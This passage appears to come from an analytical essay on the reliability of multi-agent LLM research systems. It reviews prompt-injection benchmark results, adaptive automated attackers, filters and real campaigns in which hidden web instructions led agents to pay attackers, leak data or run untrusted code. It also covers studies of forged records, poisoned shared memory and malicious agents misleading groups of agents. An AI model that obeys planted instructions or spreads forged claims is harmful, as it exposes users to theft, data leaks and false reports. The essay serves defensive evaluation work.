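OpenAI reports averages over single attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in tool results succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and in 3.32% and 2.94% against the Terra and Luna versions. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. About 2.9% of indirect attacks therefore succeeded, and at that rate 24 independent attempts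 would have about an even chance of at least one success. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between direct and indirect attacks matters for oracles because nearly everything an attacker can show them arrives in tool results.

Other tests produce higher rates. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists results from May 2026 that range from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2%. It gives one rate per model and doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers cannot compare the rates directly with Gray Swan's.

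The cheaper models that developers often use for oracles have made some progress. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. But a model can get better at resisting one kind of attack and worse at resisting another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, while Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes it as weaker against malicious text that users paste in. That weakness could also make boundary laundering between agents easier.

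### When the attacker adapts

A benchmark of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because the developer may have trained the model on similar attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who adapted to their target could defeat most published defences. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on the common tests for those tests to distinguish them. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses the company could fix before release.

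Tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, show how much the attacker's skill matters. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. In the same 40 scenarios, 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, including at least one in every scenario.

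Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real conditions. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target system is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The manufacturer's attacker, for example, would not know the orchestrator's instructions or which tools the oracle had, and might never learn whether the hidden text had worked.

An attacker can often buy access to the same model and practise attacks on it without the target noticing. Attacks also transfer between models. Anthropic's browser test uses attacks that testers developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and some of them still work on later models when no extra safeguards are in place.

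### Filters and their limits

A filter checks what goes into or comes out of an agent. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart from instructions, and a detector called Prompt Shields. Anthropic uses programs it calls probes to inspect tool results for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. Its "auto mode" adds a second check that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

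For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports these results with and without filters:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no filters | Successful attempts, filters | Scenarios broken, no filters | Scenarios broken, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
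| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The first three tests used probes as filters, and the browser test used auto mode. Against the stronger version of Shade, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. On Opus 5, the probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 90.93% to 18.21% but did not prevent a breach in any of the 40 scenarios. Probes are therefore much more useful against an attacker who gets only a few attempts.

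The coding results partly reflect a side effect of another filter. When a request looks like a cybersecurity risk, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks by the stronger Shade came through that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But those requests weren't a random sample. The software may have passed on the most dangerous ones, which would make the rest easier to resist.

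The browser test is the closest to an oracle's work. In May 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them, according to VentureBeat. In the later test of Fable 5.1, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. By a common statistical rule, if none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,100 attempts, that upper limit is about 0.3%. But the test made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario are not independent. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper limit of about 2.7%, which applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

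Filters can also reject harmless pages. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, and a filter catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of harmless pages. Out of 100,000 pages, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999, so about ten out of eleven warnings would be false. Recall notices may be especially prone to false alarms because they are full of commands, such as "stop charging the battery" and "contact your dealer". If the oracle silently drops flagged pages, it could miss the notice it was searching for.

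A check on tool calls would do little to protect the oracle's report. It can block a payment or a file transfer to a stranger, but reporting "no recall found" is a normal part of the oracle's job. Gray Swan's benchmark concentrates on irreversible actions, so a low attack success rate there does not directly measure how often a hidden instruction could make an oracle leave something out. SearchGEO comes closer to measuring this because it examined the model's final answer, but it did not tailor its hidden instructions to each model.

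### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have already published web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One website imitated software documentation and told AI agents to pay $3 for a licence key. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the imitation as the authoritative site. Both campaigns used tricks to rank high in search results and hid their instructions from human visitors.

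Zscaler tested its own agent on these websites with 26 models, and four of the models made the payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the false DeBank site to be legitimate, but no model did so when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. An oracle with the address of the regulator's real register would have a similar advantage against an imitation. The websites were real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's test environment, and Mascellino mentions no actual victims.

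In 2025, researchers found that some academic papers contained hidden text asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews, and job applicants have hidden similar requests in their CVs. It is unclear how many of these attempts to manipulate a model's judgement succeeded. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks.

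Researchers have shown that attacks on commercial products can work. In 2025, the security group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that, as Cross explains, could leak data without the user doing anything. Microsoft had already fixed it and knew of no affected customers. infosecge's *Comment and Control* describes how Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University used one family of injections against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, July 2026) reports ten trials in which the agent was asked to summarise a software project. The agent sometimes ran untrusted code, although safety classifiers reacted in four trials and the agent refused in two.

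Some attacks on agents don't involve hidden text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes different attacks that four research teams demonstrated within about ten days that July. In one, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's e-mail, documents and calendar. The software didn't check that the click was real, so even a model that ignored every hidden instruction would have been vulnerable.

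These cases show that people attempt such attacks and that some work under test conditions, but none includes an identified person or company that lost money or data to a hidden instruction. Real losses may be small so far, but they may also be hard to notice. If a hidden instruction made the oracle leave out a recall, the manufacturer would see what looked like an ordinary report and might later blame a poor search.

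### What would settle the disagreement

Optimists can point to a steep decline in how often attacks succeed. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Later that year, two of Shade's 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the same kind of setting. The tests may have used different versions of the attacker, but the difference is large. Sceptics can reply that the success rate on Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% after improvements to the attacker alone. A low rate may mean that the model is hard to attack or that nobody has yet trained a good enough attacker.

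Whether a given rate is low enough depends on how many hidden instructions the oracle meets and what it can do if it obeys one. Suppose it reads 1,000 pages a day and one of them contains a hidden instruction. If the model obeys 3% of such instructions, it will obey about one a month; at 0.1%, it will obey about one every three years. For an oracle that can only search public websites, the manufacturer might accept the lower rate and check important findings another way. If the oracle could also e-mail dealers or open company files, even one obeyed instruction in three years could be too many, which is a reason to use CaMeL or a similar design.

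A convincing test would give skilled attackers several months with the final version of a model and its filters, let them train new automated attackers against both, and pay them for each success. It would use hundreds of different research tasks, count altered or incomplete reports as well as harmful actions, and measure how many honest pages the system rejected. If attackers still failed on nearly every task, and the result held when other teams tried new methods, sceptics would have good reason to rely on training and filters for more than low-stakes searches. If new attacks kept succeeding on most tasks, optimists would have to treat low attack success rates as temporary and limit what an oracle could do after reading an untrusted page.

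## Whether a group of agents corrects an error or passes it on

Suppose the supplier has recalled revision B, but the oracle reports that it has not. Several agents handle that report before a letter goes out to dealers. People who favour larger groups of agents expect each additional agent to make catching the mistake more likely. Critics answer that most of the agents see only the report and have little to check it against. If they all accept it, the false claim appears in the orchestrator's plan, the analyst's assessment and the writer's notice. An engineer who reads all three documents may think three agents have confirmed it.

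### A forged record and a weaker reader

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested whether a strong orchestrator protects a system from a weaker sub-agent. They invented 180 facts, such as who designed a fictional treaty, so that no model could know the answers from training. Each fact had a question with two possible answers. A store of files contained one genuine record with the right answer, and they added forged records that supported the wrong one.

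A careful reader could notice that the forgeries were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct and lacked the catalogue line found in every genuine record. There were three types of forgery: notices that the earlier record had been amended, notes in which a senior archivist said that people had misread it, and sets of sources that repeated the false answer. A "stacked" forgery combined all three in five documents.

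The researchers used two commercial coding harnesses. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was the sub-agent. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol was the orchestrator and GPT-5.6 Terra was the sub-agent. The researchers also wrote a simple harness. The orchestrator either searched the files itself, sent the weaker sub-agent to search them, or sent a sub-agent as strong as itself. A run counted as a failure if the system answered correctly when the forgery was absent but gave the forger's answer when it was present.

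| Failures (out of 180 unless stated) | Orchestrator reads | Weaker sub-agent reads | Equally strong sub-agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, amendment notice | 31 | 128 | not run |
| Claude Code, amendment notice without the two signs | 175 | 173 | not run |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, repeated sources | 0 | 0 | not run |
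| Codex, stacked | 99 | 122 | not run |
| Codex, amendment notice | 172 | 180 | not run |
| Codex, amendment notice without the two signs | 180 | 180 | not run |
| Researchers' harness, repeated sources | 0 of 540 | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |
| Researchers' harness, stacked | 27 | 149 | not run |

The stacked forgery in Claude Code gives the clearest result. Opus 5 almost never accepted the forgery when it read the files itself or sent another copy of Opus 5 to read them, but the system failed in 75 of 180 runs when Haiku read them. Neither commercial product failed when the store contained no forgery, so delegation alone was harmless. Smaller tests on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive gave similar results. The system failed in none of 59 runs when the orchestrator read the files and in 32 of 60 when a weaker sub-agent did.

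According to the paper's summary, strong orchestrators made almost no errors in over 1,000 trials, but that total covers only selected forgeries. In other rows, when GPT-5.6 Sol read the files itself, it accepted the amendment notice in 172 of 180 runs and the stacked forgery in 99. Without the two signs, nearly every run failed, whichever model read the files. This is unsurprising, because a notice that has no visible flaw and says it replaces an earlier record is a fairly good reason to change one's answer. A strong reader therefore helps only if the forgery has a flaw that the reader would notice.

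The paper's title also overstates how closely a system's failures match those of its weakest agent. Haiku alone accepted the stacked forgery 136 times, while the whole system failed 75 times. The system also failed on 18 facts that Haiku alone had answered correctly. Some of this mismatch is chance, since repeated runs on the same fact gave different results 13% of the time. The instructions also differed, since a model that read the files directly had to choose between two names, while a sub-agent usually had to summarise them.

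### What the orchestrator never saw

Claude Code makes the sub-agent's messages available, so Wang and Mannby could compare what each model noticed. When Opus 5 opened the stacked forgery itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs. Summaries from the sub-agent, Haiku, mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180. The orchestrator still accepted the false answer after 21 of those 96 summaries (22%), and after 54 of the 84 that left the problem out (64%).

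Lost provenance does not explain every failure. With the archivist's note, only 55 of 180 summaries mentioned the problem. The failure rate was 4 of 55 for those summaries and 16 of 125 for the rest, which is not a statistically significant difference. The researchers also did not choose at random which summaries kept the warning, so the comparison cannot show that losing it caused the failures.

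Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion for checking. With the stacked forgery, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns with tool calls when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a single search can check a claim. They call their explanation a hypothesis because delegation changes what the orchestrator sees as well as how much it checks. Testing it would require keeping the delegation the same while forcing or forbidding one look at the original record, and they have not run that experiment.

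Models also accepted an identical false report more often when it came as a sub-agent's result (102 of 120 cases, or 85%) than when it came as a message from a fellow agent (18 of 39, or 46%). In another test, with no files to search, Claude Opus 5 gave up a correct answer 91% of the time after reading a forged document, but never when another agent merely asserted the opposite. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave up a correct answer 8% of the time after reading the document and 51% of the time after the other agent's assertion. Across 18 models, those that were better at resisting documents tended to be worse at resisting other agents, so testing a model's resistance to one is a poor way to measure its resistance to the other.

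A further simulation added an aggregator, an agent that writes the final answer from other agents' reports. An attacker argued with a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to the aggregator. In the 757 trials where the attacker had misled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error 751 times. All five aggregators repeated errors, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. When they also received the original record, they made no mistakes in 780 trials. The facts were fictional, so an aggregator without the record had no way to tell that a report was wrong, and the result reflects what the aggregators could see more than their judgement.

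In a real harness, the system failed in 15 of 40 runs without any defence. Adding a verifier that made the sub-agent quote the original record reduced this to 3 of 40, and adding one that was told only that the store might be unreliable reduced it to 1 of 40. General suspicion therefore worked about as well as requiring quotations, though the runs were too few to distinguish the two. When the orchestrator was instructed to read the record itself, none of 40 runs failed.

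### Three models and 1,189 bets

In the forged-record experiment, the genuine record was always available. On the open web, the evidence may be thin or ambiguous, and several models may misread it in the same way. Kota studied this with 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, all about bets that closed in May 2025 or later. Three models from different developers answered each question. A search service gave all three the same sources, up to ten per question, so any difference in their answers came from how they interpreted the evidence.

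| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42 |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.93 |
| Vote weighted by each model's stated confidence | 83.43 |
| Discussion, then a vote | 76.11 |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by about 12 questions. When each model instead answered, read the other two models' reasoning and answered again, the group did worse than any of the three models alone. Kota concludes that models that were confident but wrong led others to abandon correct answers.

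The counts in the same paper do not support that explanation. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two answers is far too small to lower accuracy by seven points. The models in this arrangement must already have been about 76% accurate before they saw each other's reasoning, so something else must have lowered their scores, perhaps the different prompts they received. The study gives little evidence that discussion did harm, though it does give good evidence that it did not help.

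### Why three answers can be worth little more than one

If three models are each right 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right with probability

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.91.

Kota's majority reached only 83%, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Meta's Llama model was wrong on only 19% of questions overall, but on 77% of those that DeepSeek's model got wrong. All three models were wrong on 114 of the 1,189 questions, compared with about 7 if their errors had been independent.

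Many of these shared errors came from the shared sources. For example, the three models were asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the television show *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but all three answered no. The ten sources listed other hosts and never mentioned him, and the models had no way to answer that the evidence was insufficient. Similarly, an oracle that searched ten pages about batteries and found no mention of a recall could wrongly conclude that there wasn't one, and any number of agents that read the same pages might agree.

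Sources are not the only cause of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about the law. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions. But the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often rejected the right answer in favour of a common wrong one.

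*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated votes are worth. If *N* voters have an average correlation of *ρ* between them, where 0 means that they are uncorrelated and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together, the effective number of independent voters is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

The correlations between Kota's three models ranged from 0.53 to 0.69 and averaged 0.60. Three such models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60) = 1.4 independent voters, and fifteen would count as 1.6. Adding more such models never raises the count above 1 / 0.60 = 1.7. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also concludes from the underlying mathematics that adding agents does not make the majority steadily more reliable if the correlation stays above zero.

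Better models may not stop a group of agents from passing on errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models were individually accurate, and when they shared a developer or base architecture. This is a further reason to run a second oracle on another company's model.

### When to pass a question to a person

Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that the majority answer may be wrong. In Kota's study, the three models gave the same answer to 978 questions, and 88.3% of those answers were right. On the 211 questions where they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time.

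A simple rule would accept unanimous answers and send split votes to a person. It would catch fewer than half the errors, because 114 of the majority's 203 wrong answers were unanimous. Kota therefore proposes a stricter rule, under which the system settles a question by itself only if all three models agree and their average stated confidence is high (above 0.91 in this data). This rule accepted 563 questions, or 47% of the total, and left the other 53% for people to settle. Of the accepted answers, 97.9% were right, compared with only 75.4% of unanimous answers given with lower confidence. Stated confidence therefore helped a lot in telling right answers from wrong ones when the models agreed, but it made almost no difference when they were split.

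The 97.9% may be optimistic, because Kota chose the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same questions. The study included no planted pages. A planted page that convinced only two of the three models would cause a split that alerts a person, but if it convinced all three, they might well be confident too, and the rule would let the answer through. The 1/*q* limit on evidence that one party may control applies to agents that read the same page, no matter how many there are.

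The battery manufacturer could therefore let a unanimous "recalled" stand but still send every "not recalled" to its safety engineer.

### Groups with a misled member

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Becker, Wahle and colleagues tested how false information affects agents that are trying to help. Three copies of an open model answered questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality after one, two or all three of them had read a misleading passage. The researchers compared a debate among the three with a simple vote among three copies that had read the same passages but never communicated. This comparison separates the benefit of discussion from the benefit of including agents that had not read the falsehood.

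With one misled agent in three, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misled agent sometimes persuaded the others. In a silent vote, they outvoted it. With two or three misled agents, debate was often better, by up to 24 points, although one of the three models improved on only some of the questions. A group whose members had all read the falsehood still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing.

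Misled agents were no more persuasive than other agents that disagreed with the group. They had more influence because they disagreed more often and because of when they spoke. Other agents adopted the misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. An orchestrator that receives several reports one at a time might therefore do better to collect them all before reading any.

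Becker and colleagues used only passages that two judging models had confirmed as supporting a wrong answer, so typical misinformation would do less damage. Their agents could also often work out the answer from what they already knew. If all the agents had read a forged notice about a recall that took place after their training, they would have no such knowledge, and discussion might not help them correct the error.

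Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied longer tasks in which a planner divided the work and agents chose whom to message. They introduced false claims through one agent's instructions, one agent's tool or a shared database, which reduced the share of tasks completed from 87% to 68%. Adding a correcting agent that watched the busiest and most suspicious message channels raised success under attack by about 10%.

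Having a second model in the group does not reliably stop an attacker who has tuned a text to mislead the first. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) optimised such texts against one small open model and then paired it with various partners. The pair agreed on the attacker's answer in about 8% of cases when the partner was a different model, 58% with another and 97% with a third, compared with 99% when the partner was a copy of the targeted model. The models tested were older than the ones in current research systems.

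### How the shape of the network affects an error

How agents are linked affects how far an error spreads. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) compared five arrangements: a chain, a ring, a star with one central agent, a partly connected mesh, and a fully connected network. They replaced selected answers with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed. Decisions changed most in the chain and ring and least in the mesh and fully connected network. In the star, a biased answer had more effect when it came from the central agent than from one at the edge. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for false statements. They spread faster and further from central agents, while the network often limited the spread of those that began at the edge.

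The biased answers in Chataigner and colleagues' tests were decisions about things such as a person's likely income, and were not necessarily false. Every agent also had the same information about the case from the start, so each could form its own opinion. An orchestrator that depends on an oracle for outside information lacks that advantage.

More links can also help an error spread. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapt a model of how diseases spread. Suppose each agent has *k* links, *τ* is the average number of times an agent passes a false claim along each link before someone corrects it, and *q* is the probability that an agent that receives the claim adopts it. One misled agent then misleads, on average,

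*R* = *qτk*

others. If *R* is below 1, the error tends to die out, and if *R* is above 1, it tends to multiply. But agents also need links in order to compare answers. In the paper's example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, independently of each other, and each needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With *τ* = 0.12 and *q* = 1/3, any *k* from 16 to 24 satisfies both requirements. If *q* doubles to 2/3, then *R* is already 1.28 at 16 links, and no number of links satisfies both.

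The researchers also tested six copies of Grok 4.3. When each agent had two links, an average of 0.67 neighbours adopted a false claim directly from the first agent. That average rose to 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. Each neighbour's chance of adopting the claim stayed at one in three, so the increase came from exposing more agents to it.

The two sets of results are compatible. An agent in a dense network receives the error from more agents, but it also receives messages from more agents that don't share the error. An agent in a chain receives messages only from the one before it. A system with one oracle works like a chain for outside information, because a claim passes from the page to the oracle, then to the orchestrator, then to the writer. If more writers and analysts are added after the oracle, the error can spread to more agents, but the system doesn't gain any that could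 contradict it.

### Errors that stay in the shared memory

Some systems store records of successful work so that agents can reuse them in later tasks. A false claim in such a record can outlast the original conversation and carry more authority when agents reuse it. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied groups of three agents, one of them malicious. During earlier tasks, the malicious agent helped the group reach the right answer but added a false remark about a future question. The system saved the whole record, including the false remark, because the task had succeeded.

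On a test of common misconceptions, the group gave the attacker's answer 79.5% of the time when it retrieved that record and the malicious agent pointed to it. When the malicious agent stated the same falsehood in the discussion with no record behind it, the group gave that answer 18.1% of the time. When the group retrieved the record with the malicious agent gone, it still gave the attacker's answer 60.2% of the time. The other agents apparently treated a remark in the record of a successful task as something the group had established, although the success had confirmed only the answer to a different question.

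A more selective memory system reduced the full attack's success rate from 79.5% to 34.2%, and an auditor that reviewed the original memory system's records afterwards reduced it to 45.8%. The attacker had unusual advantages, since it knew the future question and could choose which earlier tasks to use. But an honest oracle could leave a similar record by mistake. If it correctly finds a recall of revision A but wrongly adds that revision B is unaffected, the system may store the whole report as a success.

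Checking whether the group answered correctly would not reveal such a remark. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different parts of a medical case or a disaster report. They put misleading evidence in one agent's part and in the material all the agents shared. On average the groups answered 64.7% of questions correctly, but many questions did not depend on the false facts. The groups identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time and scored 43.1% for producing an accurate shared record.

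The errors mattered when the next task was broader. The researchers took 100 medical cases where the group had answered correctly but left false information in the record, and had a model write a full clinical plan from each record. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the reliable record. In the battery system, a false serial number might not affect whether the agents correctly report that a recall exists, but it would matter once the writer had to tell dealers which batteries to return.

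Wan and colleagues therefore recommend checking information before the agents share it. Their method compares the agents' private evidence, looks for the unreliable source, and removes unsupported facts from the shared record one by one. With GPT-5 on one set of medical cases, the method raised the shared record's accuracy score from 33% to 79%, but raised the share of correct answers only from 86% to 89%. Measuring only the answers would have missed most of the improvement.

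### When groups recover

Groups do much better when an agent can check a claim for itself. In mathematics, an agent with the right argument can show the others each step. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* gives this as a reason why discussion helps there. Kota cites earlier work in which debate raised accuracy in arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. Ahn and Chang's results show the same difference. When agents retrieved a poisoned record, it misled them in 38% of cases on a test that rewards step-by-step reasoning, but in over 80% on medical facts and common misconceptions.

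A recall falls between these. No agent can work out from general knowledge whether the supplier recalled revision B, but an agent that can open the regulator's register can check in one step. If the orchestrator cannot open the register, discussing the oracle's report further is unlikely to help.

The evidence on verifiers supports the same conclusion. Becker and colleagues added a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the agents voted, and it never improved accuracy. Wang and Mannby's verifiers worked well, but their system could retrieve the genuine record from the store. Timing may also have mattered, because Becker and colleagues' verifier listed the claims only after the agents had stated their answers.

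Adding a warning takes fewer resources than adding a verifier. Becker and colleagues added one sentence to the agents' instructions, saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the falsehood, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points when the agents decided by voting. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

Voting helps under narrower conditions, when most agents have not seen the error and don't share the weakness that produced it. Five copies of one model that read the same misleading selection of true statements, as in the true-fragments study, meet neither condition.

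### Separating discussion, shared evidence and a weak reader

None of these studies varies all three suspected causes of failure. Wang and Mannby varied the reader's strength but did not have several readers discuss the files. Kota varied whether models discussed their answers but always gave them the same evidence. Becker and colleagues separated discussion from exposure to a falsehood, but their agents did not search.

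A combined experiment could test eight versions of one system, varying whether the readers are weak or strong, whether they search separately or share one set of pages, and whether they discuss their findings or only vote. Every version would need the same prompts and the same limit on model calls. The researchers would record each agent's answer before any discussion, to tell whether the discussion caused a low score or the answers were already wrong. The questions should concern facts that no model had learned, and the stores should contain genuine corrections as well as forgeries.

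In half of the runs with weak readers, the orchestrator would also have to open one original record before answering, and in the other half it could not open any. If the forced check reduced failures to the level of a strong reader, that would support Wang and Mannby's hypothesis about skipped checking. If failures stayed high, the sub-agent's report would be misleading the orchestrator even after it had opened an original record.

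The other comparisons would show where to spend money. If separate searches greatly reduced the number of unanimous wrong answers, a developer should pay for a second oracle with different sources. If strong readers accounted for most of the improvement, a more capable model for the oracle would be the better investment. Discussion would be worth paying for only if it beat a silent vote among the same agents with the same pages. In Becker and colleagues' tests, a debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the silent vote used fewer than 5,000.
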